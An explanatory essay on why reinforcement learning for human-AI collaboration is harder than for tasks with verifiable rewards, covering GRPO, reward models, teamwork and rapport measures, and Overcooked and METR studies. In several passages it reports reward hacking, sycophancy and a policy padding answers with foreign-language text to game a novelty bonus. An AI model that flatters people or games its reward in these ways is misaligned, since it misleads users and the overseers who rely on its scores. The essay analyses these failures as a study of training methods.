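# Why reinforcement learning for collaboration is harder than for verifiable tasks

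## What makes a reward verifiable, and what does collaboration lack?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reinforcement learning late in training, once a model can already write fluent text. They call the model being trained the *policy* because it is in effect a rule for choosing the next response.

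A *verifiable reward* comes from a check that a short program can run, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a program can compare a model's solution to a competition math problem with the known answer, or run a piece of code against its tests. No such program exists for collaboration. When a person and a model plan an experiment together, or turn a muddled draft into a good one, someone has to decide what counts as success and then judge how well the collaboration went. Success covers the result, the shared understanding, and the person's control over the work. That judgment can be wrong, and the model's manner can sway it.

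### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training on verifiable rewards in unusual detail. For each question, the policy generates sixteen separate, complete attempts at an answer, called *rollouts*. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ, and some reach the right answer while others don't. A program scores each rollout, and the trainer adjusts the policy to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each training step covered 32 questions, or 512 rollouts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored rollouts.

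For mathematics, a program compared the policy's final answer, given in a fixed format such as a box, with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler checked the code against prepared test cases. A second, smaller check rewarded the policy for placing its reasoning between the designated markers, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

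To turn scores into adjustments, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the company's researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, trains a second large model to predict how well an answer is likely to turn out, and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO does without the second model and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's *advantage*:

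$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy. In the basic version, every word of a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too.

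### Four answers and four conversation openings

Suppose the policy gives four answers to a mathematics problem and the program scores them 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update pushes the policy towards the two correct answers and away from the two wrong ones, as intended.

Now suppose the policy writes four ways of opening a conversation, and one person rates them 7, 8, 7 and 8 out of ten. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is again 0.5, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1, exactly as large as before. The formula removes the original scale, so adding 7 to every score or multiplying every score by a tenth doesn't change the advantages. The step from 7 to 8 therefore counts as much as the step from wrong to right.

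That would be fine if the 8s were reliably better than the 7s. But if the four openings are equally good and each is rated 7 or 8 with equal probability, all four ratings agree in only one group out of eight. In the other seven, the trainer scales up a meaningless difference and updates the policy on it. These random errors point in different directions from one group to the next, so they partly cancel over a long run, though they make training slower and less stable. A consistent bias in the ratings, such as one towards longer or more complimentary openings, does not cancel, so the policy learns it.

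*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation gives every prompt the same spread, so where the answers barely differ in quality, the division mostly enlarges noise. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on open-ended requests, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, was 48.7% with the division and 52.6% without it. Its creative-writing score on a second test, Arena-Hard, was 61.1 with the division and 68.1 without it, though the error ranges just overlap. In mathematics, where the rewards were a clean 0 or 1, the division made little difference. An AI model judged both open-ended tests, so the gains are on a substitute measure of quality.

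*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a similar result: under this scaling, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training recommendation systems, calculates an extreme case in which the vote of one respondent out of 40 earns the same advantage as the agreement of all 40. The problem was less severe in its experiments. With a control on length, training on averaged votes worked well enough, and the smaller of the models tested did better with the scaling than without it.

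*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already proposed dropping the division for a different reason: it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dropping it also partly helps with the openings. Their advantages shrink to plus or minus 0.5, while right and wrong answers marked 10 and 0 on the same ten-point scale would get plus or minus 5. These sizes are sensible, but the signs of the openings' advantages still depend on whatever rating the person happened to give. As *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out for AI graders, an error about as large as the true difference can make a positive advantage negative.

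### Where the reward comes from

Programmatic checks are the simplest source of verifiable rewards. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes one. A model reads military press releases from Afghanistan and must extract the date, the province, the type of event and the number of people detained. A few lines of code compare each field with an answer key and return the fraction that match. If the output isn't in the required format, the code returns zero without checking the fields.

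For requests with no answer key, developers have mostly turned to human comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A separate model, the *reward model*, then learns from many thousands of such choices to predict which response people would prefer. In the usual form it gives each response a number, and the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

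$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Once trained, the reward model can score any number of rollouts with no person present. Lambert says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the approach works as well as it does partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

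Lambert calls this preference data a "proxy signal". A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that training rewards in place of the quality people want. Developers want a helpful answer but reward a predicted preference, because they can compute the prediction.

The third source is an *AI judge*, a language model that reads the task and the response and gives a grade, usually based on a written list of criteria called a *rubric*. It can also rank several rollouts, which is easier than giving an absolute grade. Judges can grade anything that someone can describe in words, and they cost much less than people. But they are inconsistent. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* reports that a judge can give the same content different scores when only the presentation changes.

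In practice these sources overlap. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses for its general-purpose training stage, but another of the company's language models supplied the preferences. DeepSeek showed each pair to that model four times, with the two responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

They included preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to *reward hacking*, in which the policy gains a high reward in a way the designers did not want. In conversation, a familiar form of this problem is *sycophancy*, agreeing with people or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. If the people who make the comparisons like agreement, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement highly.

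### What a good check provides

AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to verify. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does people any good. Wei's "verifier's law" is that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and the scores can rank solutions more finely than right or wrong.

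A rating out of ten meets the last of Wei's criteria better than an answer key does, but it does badly on the rest. Conversation also requires that the attempt be unable to influence the checker, which Wei does not list separately.

| What a good check provides | Comparing a final answer with a key | Asking a person to rate a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Anyone who runs the program gets the same mark | Two sensible people can disagree |
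| Speed | A fraction of a second | At least as long as the conversation |
| Low cost | Almost nothing per attempt | A person's time, every time |
| Repeatability | The same answer always gets the same mark | The same person may give a 7 today and an 8 tomorrow |
| Resistance to influence | Tone and length have no effect on the mark | Charm, flattery and length may all raise it |

The speed and cost rows of this table matter a good deal. If each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts had been a ten-minute conversation with a person, the run would have taken nearly 890,000 hours of conversation, or some 440 years of full-time work. Karpathy adds in *Verifiability* that a training task must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same point. A person can't be reset like a mathematics problem, because someone starting the same conversation for the sixteenth time remembers the first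 fifteen.

A computer can check answers that no person could assess by reading. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, for many mathematicians the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it, and all the steps held. No readable version exists, and Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). This is evidence of what a checker makes possible rather than of any particular training method. Still, it is hard to imagine an equivalent check for a conversation, where the person's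 experience is part of what the score has to measure.

The verifier's law is still a rule of thumb. Wei supports it by noting that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. The second fact weakens the first as evidence, because such benchmarks can't show how AI would have done on tasks that are hard to check. Mathematics offers better support. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) is greatly impressed by the recent advances in mathematics but concedes that they lean towards work that depends mostly on verification, such as finding counterexamples, and away from inventing new theories.

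The stage-by-stage scores in *DeepSeek-R1* offer rough evidence that skill acquired on checkable tasks carries over only weakly to other tasks. During the stage that concentrated on reasoning, the AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The large gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard (to 87.6 and 92.3) came later, mostly in the final stage, which used preference-based rewards. The comparison is partly circular, though, because DeepSeek had collected its preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the final stage trained the model on something close to the test.

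### Programs can be fooled too

A verifiable reward can still be exploited. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports a second experiment, which aimed for varied solutions to mathematics problems. It multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a measure of novelty, the share of short word sequences that appeared in no other rollout of the group. A program computed the entire reward, without any subjective judgment. The policy began inserting passages in another language and remarks about the problem's difficulty, which counted as novel word sequences. First-attempt accuracy ended about a point lower than without the novelty bonus.

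Even a right-or-wrong reward carries some noise. A policy can reach the correct answer by luck, and GRPO gives that answer a large advantage when success is rare. By the formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a single correct rollout among sixteen gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct rollout in an evenly split group. The advantage is the same whether the answer came from sound reasoning or a guess. Answer keys also contain mistakes. In the press-release data, 197 of the 4,822 entries spell the province of Paktia as "paktya", so a model that wrote the usual spelling would be marked wrong.

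Collaboration therefore differs from verifiable tasks in degree, and much of the difference is in how easily errors can be found and fixed. Foreign-language padding is easy to spot in the transcripts, and the developer who noticed "paktya" needed one line of code to make the two spellings count as the same place. But when a person gives an opening an 8 because it was flattering, that score looks the same in the training data as an 8 given to a useful opening.

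## What would a score for good co-working have to measure?

A score for good co-working would have to measure four separate things: the joint result, the process, the relationship, and the lasting effect on the person. Suppose a scientist and a model spend an afternoon writing a grant application. The score would have to cover how good the application is, how smoothly the work went, whether the scientist came to trust the model or found it tiresome, and whether the scientist is now better or worse able to write the next application alone.

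Psychologists, therapists and roboticists have ways of measuring most of this, but they designed those measures to describe teams. A measure that describes a team accurately can still work poorly as a training reward.

### The result and the process

*Is there a "Big Five" in Teamwork?* (Salas, Sims and Burke, 2005) distinguishes team performance from team effectiveness. Performance is only the outcome, while effectiveness also includes how the members worked together. The distinction matters because a team's success also depends on events outside the team. For example, a grant application can win because the other entries were weak.

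Of the four, the result is the easiest to measure. A researcher can time the work, count the errors, or ask a judge who doesn't know whether AI was involved to grade it. Even so, it is easy to count the wrong thing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that earlier field experiments counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, since code can get wordier and one change can become three. They instead had developers define each task in advance, and compared completion times:

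$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Here $E$ means the average. $S$ is −50% if tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% if they take twice as long.

For the process, Salas and colleagues searched twenty years of research, found more than 138 models of team effectiveness, and reduced them to five components. Each component comes with behaviours an observer can look for. The last column gives examples from the grant application.

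| Component | What an observer looks for | With a writing assistant, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Team leadership | Members clarify roles and combine their contributions | The pair agree who drafts and who checks |
| Mutual performance monitoring | Members spot each other's mistakes and give feedback | The model notices a wrong total in the budget, and the scientist catches an invented reference |
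| Backup behaviour | A member sees that another is overloaded and takes on some of the work | The model offers to format the references on deadline day |
| Adaptability | Members notice a change and make a new plan | The funder halves the page limit, and the pair decide what to cut |
| Team orientation | Members weigh each other's ideas and put the shared goal first | The scientist considers the model's outline on its merits, and the model does the same with the scientist's |

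Three mechanisms hold these components together: mutual trust, a shared mental model (a common picture of the task and of how each member will act), and closed-loop communication, in which the receiver acknowledges a message and the sender checks that the receiver understood it as intended.

An observer could look for most of these behaviours in a transcript. But Salas and colleagues supply a framework rather than a questionnaire, so someone still has to decide how often each behaviour should occur and how much it should count. More of a behaviour isn't always better, since few people want a partner who comments on every slip.

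Roboticists call well-coordinated joint action *fluency*. Four common measures of it are the share of time when the person is idle, the share when the robot is idle, the share when both are active, and the *functional delay*, the gap between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next. Suppose a person and a robot take 600 seconds to assemble a table. The person waits for 60 of those seconds, and the robot waits for a different 120. Human idle time is then 10%, robot idle time is 20%, and both are active for the remaining 70%.

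These measures fit less well when an AI agent works alone for a long stretch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software developers often started an unrelated task while they waited for an agent. During that time they were working, but not collaborating with the agent. METR also found that some of them then had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

The process also takes effort from the person, which is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill in just after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort, and frustration from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare these six items in all fifteen possible pairs, each time picking the one that contributed more to the workload. Each item's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the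 final score is the weighted average of the ratings. A lower workload isn't always better, because someone learning to write grant applications, for example, has to put in some effort.

### The relationship

*Rapport* is the everyday word for two people getting on well. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides it into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. Researchers measure rapport by asking the partners how the interaction felt or by having observers rate a video of it.

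Rapport depends on positivity, attentiveness and coordination, but people easily mistake positivity for the whole. A cheerful assistant that loses track of the problem has only positivity, which matters when developers train models for warmth. Attentiveness and coordination aren't enough either, since two people having a row attend closely to each other and may time their replies very well.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also propose that the weights of the three components change as a relationship develops. If they are right, a formula with fixed weights can't suit both a first conversation and a hundredth. Much of the research on rapport concerns nonverbal behaviour such as movement, which a typed conversation doesn't have. Anyone scoring rapport in text would have to find substitutes, such as whether the model returns to a point the person made ten messages ago, and show that they work.

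The Working Alliance Inventory comes from psychotherapy and may suit co-working better. The original version has 36 statements, which a client or therapist rates from 1 to 7 by how often each is true. A third of them concern agreement on goals, a third agreement on the tasks meant to achieve those goals, and a third the bond between the two people. Two-thirds of the score is about whether the partners are trying to do the same thing in the same way, which is much of what a person wants from a model too. The client and therapist can each fill in a version, and researchers can compare the two. A model can also fill one in, but training can shape its answers like any other text it produces.

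### What the work leaves the person with

To find out whether someone has gained or lost skill, a researcher can test them alone, before the collaboration and some weeks after it. This is slow, and it needs a comparison group of people who did the same work without AI, because people tend to improve at anything they practise.

Independence is harder to measure. METR ran an experiment in which developers had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers declined to take part for that reason. One who did take part compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. AI may save so much time that working without it makes little sense, but some people may also have lost some of their ability or patience for unaided work. A refusal looks the same in both cases, so a trainer who counted reliance on AI as success would sometimes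 reward dependence.

Researchers can measure control by asking people whether they could steer the work, or by seeing whether they choose partners they can steer over partners they can't.

### Reliability, validity and training

A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. For example, the same person gives the same answer a week later, or two observers give the same transcript similar marks. A measure is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but gives the wrong weight.

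Showing that a score is valid takes work. In *Coordinated movement and rapport in teacher-student interactions*, raters watched video clips of a teacher and a student and judged their synchrony, or how well their movements fitted together. Some clips were fakes that combined footage of the two people from different moments. The raters saw more synchrony in the real clips, so they were picking up something that happened between the two people. Participants in clips with more synchrony also tended to report more rapport, even after the researchers controlled for how friendly each person looked.

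Another problem with teamwork questionnaires is that researchers disagree about what teamwork is. Porter describes "multiple and divergent conceptualizations" of it and uncertainty about its dimensions. Rosenstein (1994) tested the validity of scales for nine components, including communication, feedback and coordination, while Salas and colleagues list five. The two lists can't both be the natural way to divide up teamwork, but either might be good enough for comparing teams.

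Even a highly valid questionnaire can make a bad reward. Imagine that clients rate human consultants, and that each rating is the sum of competence and charm. Competence varies a lot between consultants, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Charm varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and is unrelated to competence. The correlation between rating and competence is then

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+0.5^2}} \approx 0.97,$$

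where 1 would be perfect. Any psychologist would be delighted with that. But suppose a policy can gain three points of charm more easily than one point of competence. Training on the ratings will mostly make it charming. The original study couldn't have revealed this, because none of the consultants in it were anything like that charming.

The same goes for observed behaviour. Acknowledging messages is a good sign in a human team, partly because people who do it have usually read and understood the message. But a policy can learn to start every reply by restating the request, whether or not it then does what the person asked.

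### Better than either alone

The measures also conflict with one another, and the joint result can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. *Complementarity* means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

Suppose a person and an AI each make the same 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on another 20, and only the person is right on the last 10. Alone, the person scores 70 and the AI scores 80. If the person could always tell whom to believe when they disagree, the pair would score 90. If the person tosses a coin on each disagreement, the pair will average 75, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat 80, the person has to choose correctly in more than 20 of the 30 disagreements. Using the pair's score as a reward raises a separate problem, because the score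 doesn't show which partner was responsible for it.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and results were better when the task was to create something, such as a text. Pairs tended to do better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would do. If anything, stronger models make it harder for a pair to outperform both partners, because they raise the score the pair has to beat.

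Newer work tries to explain when advice helps. According to *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a WebWire press release from November 2026, researchers at MIT built a mathematical model of a person who combines their own information with an AI's. They focused on two mistakes, which are trusting the AI too much or too little, and *correlation neglect*, in which the person counts the same evidence twice because they don't realise that the AI's advice repeats information they already have.

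Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a fracture is as likely as not, then sees a shadow on an X-ray that makes a fracture three times as likely as no fracture. The physical examination favors no fracture by five to one. Together these give odds of 3 to 5, or a 38% chance of a fracture. The AI has seen only the X-ray, and it also puts the odds of a fracture at 3 to 1. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence, they count the shadow twice and get odds of 9 to 5, or a 64% chance of a fracture, which is a worse estimate than they would have made without the AI.

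In the MIT model, when overlap is high and the person neglects it, the pair does worse than either partner alone. A more capable AI makes this worse because it gives stronger support to what the person already believes. Some distrust can help because it offsets the double counting. These results come from a model of people, and real radiologists may handle overlap better or worse. Still, the results suggest that an AI trained only to be right may be a poorer partner than one trained to be right about what the person is likely to miss.

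### People like control, and misjudge speed

People can also prefer a partner for reasons that have little to do with the result. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. One chef was a person and the other a policy trained with reinforcement learning. During training, they added rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as delivering dishes, and showed the policy the current settings, so it learned to change its behaviour when the settings changed.

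The main experiment had 116 participants, who earned a bonus for every dish delivered. Each participant played with three versions of the same policy. In one version, they chose settings that encouraged or discouraged two of the AI's behaviors, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In another, they could see the settings but not change them, and in the third, the settings were hidden. After each round, they rated the AI partner on a 21-step scale.

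With the score held equal, participants rated the controllable partner 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the hidden one. An extra point of score went with a slightly smaller increase in enjoyment, 1.23 steps. Participants also rated the controllable partner 1.55 steps more effective at the same score, so the effectiveness question was partly measuring something other than the score. A trainer who used these ratings as a reward could raise them by making people feel in charge, without improving the score.

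Seeing a partner's settings accounted for most of how predictable it seemed, and being able to choose them also increased enjoyment and perceived effectiveness. Participants rated a partner lower when it seemed to ignore its settings, especially if they had chosen those settings themselves.

At the end of each kitchen layout, participants picked a partner for one last round, and most chose the controllable one. In three of the five layouts, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this to mean that people will accept a lower score for a more predictable partner. That may be right, but many participants can't have known which settings scored best after three short rounds with the controls.

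People do often prefer the partner that performs better. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 59 people compared this kind of policy, with its controls hidden, against one that had trained only with copies of itself. In four of the five layouts, the policy with hidden controls delivered more dishes, and people preferred it. Preference is a decent guide to performance when one partner is clearly better, but a weaker one when the options are nearly equal, like the four conversation openings rated 7 or 8.

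People can also be wrong about the result itself. Becker and colleagues at METR asked 16 experienced developers to supply 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts also predicted reductions, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

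The tools in that trial date from early 2025 and are long out of date. The misjudgment matters more for a reward. These were skilled people who had logged their own hours on every task, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. If each had scored the AI on how much time it saved, the AI would have earned high marks for slowing them down. (The slowdown itself is less certain than the figure of 19% suggests, since the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.)

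METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to these problems. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how large.

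People's guesses about time can still be useful, however. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most. On tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the estimate was 12%. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if an earlier group was badly wrong about how much.

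### What one developer thinks an assistant owes people

In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts five values at the centre, and they match the four components well.

The first value is faithfulness to human intent, which resembles the goal and task agreement of the Working Alliance Inventory. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the rest. Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, which gives people a reason to trust it. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the fourth component. Care includes doing work that people can rely on. Harm minimisation has no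 counterpart among the four components. Two partners who write fake product reviews quickly and pleasantly, and both get better at it, would get full marks on a score that covers only the pair.

OpenAI also distinguishes between what a person wants now and what they would want after some thought. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. OpenAI gives the example of someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the person may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their later view as a decision they have already made. Anyone designing a score therefore has to decide when to ask for a rating, because the person may give an assistant that sharpens the email a 9 that evening and a 3 the next week.

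Mowshowitz doesn't object to the values but notes that they often conflict, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI cut the sections on loving humanity and being curious as though they were matters of style. His complaint is partly about how the model relates to people, since OpenAI has retired most of its detailed guidance on manner and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, and that it admits its models don't yet fully follow the document. The Spec describes OpenAI's aims but gives no formula for weighing one value against another.

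### Can there be one score?

Training needs a score because GRPO and similar methods use a single number for each attempt. Such a number may exist. People often make overall judgments about partners, as when they decide whom to hire again, and the participants in the cooking game had no trouble picking one partner for the last round.

The case against a common score starts from how much people and tasks differ. *Common metrics for human robot interaction* says robots have such diverse uses that a set of metrics to fit them all may not be feasible. It suggests falling back on familiar rating scales, such as the Cooper-Harper scale that test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles, but concedes that these don't guarantee comparable scores across applications.

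A second difficulty is that people using the same application may weigh the result and their own learning differently. Say one assistant does the work itself and scores 9 for the result and 3 for what the person learns, while another teaches as it goes and scores 6 and 8. Someone with a deadline tonight might put 80% of the weight on the result, which gives the first assistant 7.8 and the second 6.4. A student might put only 30% on the result, which gives them 4.8 and 7.4. If a developer trains on the average of the two sets of weights, the second assistant scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.3, even though the first is better for the person with the deadline.

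A compromise is to keep one formula and let each person supply the weights. NASA-TLX has done this for decades with its fifteen pairs. McDonald and Gonzalez did something similar when they trained a single policy to follow whatever settings a player chose:

$$r' = R + \psi_1(\omega_1) + \psi_2(\omega_2) + \psi_3(\omega_3)$$

$R$ is the shared reward for a delivered dish, and each $\psi$ is an extra reward for one job, which depends on its weight $\omega$. This seems the most promising answer to the claim that people want different partners, because it allows for those differences and still gives the trainer a number. But it worked in a game where a program can count onions, and no program can measure during a conversation how much more capable someone has become.

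People may also not know their own weights, or may choose weights they later regret, as when a student asks for a finished essay at midnight. The model could try to infer better weights from context, and the revised Model Spec gives it guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. But it would be guessing, and in the student's case it would have to choose between the request it received and the one it thinks the student should have made.

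## Why is collaboration hard to train even when the score is known?

Training a good collaborator poses two difficulties. The developer has to define the reward, and the policy has to earn it alongside a partner it doesn't control. The simplified *Overcooked* from McDonald and Gonzalez's experiments removes the first difficulty, because a program counts the soups and more soups are better. Even with this exact score, a policy can learn to play very well and still be a bad partner for a person.

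### Practising with copies

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version of the game. Three onions fill a pot, the soup cooks for 20 time steps, and each delivery earns a shared 20 points. At every step, a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them.

The usual way to train a policy for a two-player game is *self-play*, in which it practises with copies of itself. This needs no human players and has produced programs that can compete with experts at Go and StarCraft. Those games are competitive, and Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to show why self-play can fail when the game is cooperative. In the competitive example, the policy picks a move that will earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative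 example, two perfect players can earn 8 points together, so the policy makes the first move towards that score. When its partner then makes the wrong move, they get 1 point, the worst result in the game. A policy that has practised only with skilled copies of itself has had no reason to allow for mistakes, which can only help it when an opponent makes them but hurt both players when a partner does.

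Even a partner who makes no mistakes can be a problem, because there may be several good ways to do the same job. Copies of an agent that train together can settle on a convention that nobody else knows. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints about their cards, one group of AI agents came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

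As an alternative to self-play, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used the recordings to train a model that imitates a human player by predicting what a person would do next. They then trained a policy to earn points alongside this model. The model was a crude imitation, and it sometimes walked into the other chef repeatedly until a hand-written rule made it take a random step.

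Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of three AI partners. One partner had trained through self-play, another with a varied population of AI players, and the third with a model that imitated people. Teams with the third partner scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for the lead in the other two. In some cases they also outscored pairs of people.

The self-play policy's failures were often simple. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one, so it stood waiting for the person to collect a soup while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. People learned to stay out of its path, which raised the team's soup count, but a trainer who looked only at the count would credit the policy. This makes *credit assignment*, working out which partner's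 actions caused a result, difficult even with an exact score.

The imitation may have helped simply because it behaved erratically, which could have made the policy robust to all sorts of partners, human or not. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the policy trained with a varied population also struggled. Later work suggests that variety can help more than their results implied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained on deliberately different conventions, had a higher average score than an expert human partner.

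Variety among high-scoring partners still isn't enough if the person wants something that the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and is making tomato soup. An agent trained with a pool of good players ignores the tomatoes and adds onions, and the mixed soup matches no order, so it earns no points. The paper proposes adding partners with such preferences to the training pool, even when the preferences lower the score. That would help the agent cooperate, but it brings back the problem of defining the reward, because a person who would rather make tomato soup, even if it means making fewer soups, doesn't agree that more soups are better.

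### The same partner at human speed

Partners can also be mismatched in timing. An *Overcooked* policy normally takes an action on every frame of the game, much faster than a person can. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez had people play 20 rounds with the same self-play policy, either at this speed or slowed to the pace of human players. The final samples had 91 people at machine speed, 85 at human speed, and 62 pairs of people who played with each other.

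They compared the mixed teams' deliveries with those of the better uniform team, which could be two people or two copies of the AI:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{X_{HC}}{\max(X_H, X_C)}$$

Here $X_{HC}$ is the average number of soups made by a person and an AI together, $X_H$ by two people, and $X_C$ by two AIs. A value above 1 means the mixed team does best. The value was 0.13 at machine speed and 0.75 at human speed, so the mixed team did not do best at either speed.

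Much of the rise from 0.13 to 0.75 probably comes from a smaller denominator rather than better teamwork. At machine speed, two AIs delivered far more soups than any other pairing. Slowing them down brought them level with pairs of people, so the mixed teams were measured against a much lower score. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the pace didn't improve the team's overall performance.

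Slowing the AI to human speed did improve the division of labour. At machine speed, people did more than the AI on all three jobs, even though the AI was faster. At human speed, the AI concentrated on onions while people did more of the plating. Roessling and colleagues' measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39. The policy had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so its training had not covered people who seemed to stand still for many frames. Training at a range of speeds might therefore help more than slowing the policy down afterwards, but the researchers leave that for future work.

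### When only the person knows the goal

In *Overcooked*, both players know what the score rewards. In most real collaboration, the person knows roughly what they want and the assistant has to find out. An *assistance game* puts this into mathematics. The person and the assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but it depends on a goal, written $\theta$, that only the person can see. Both try to maximise

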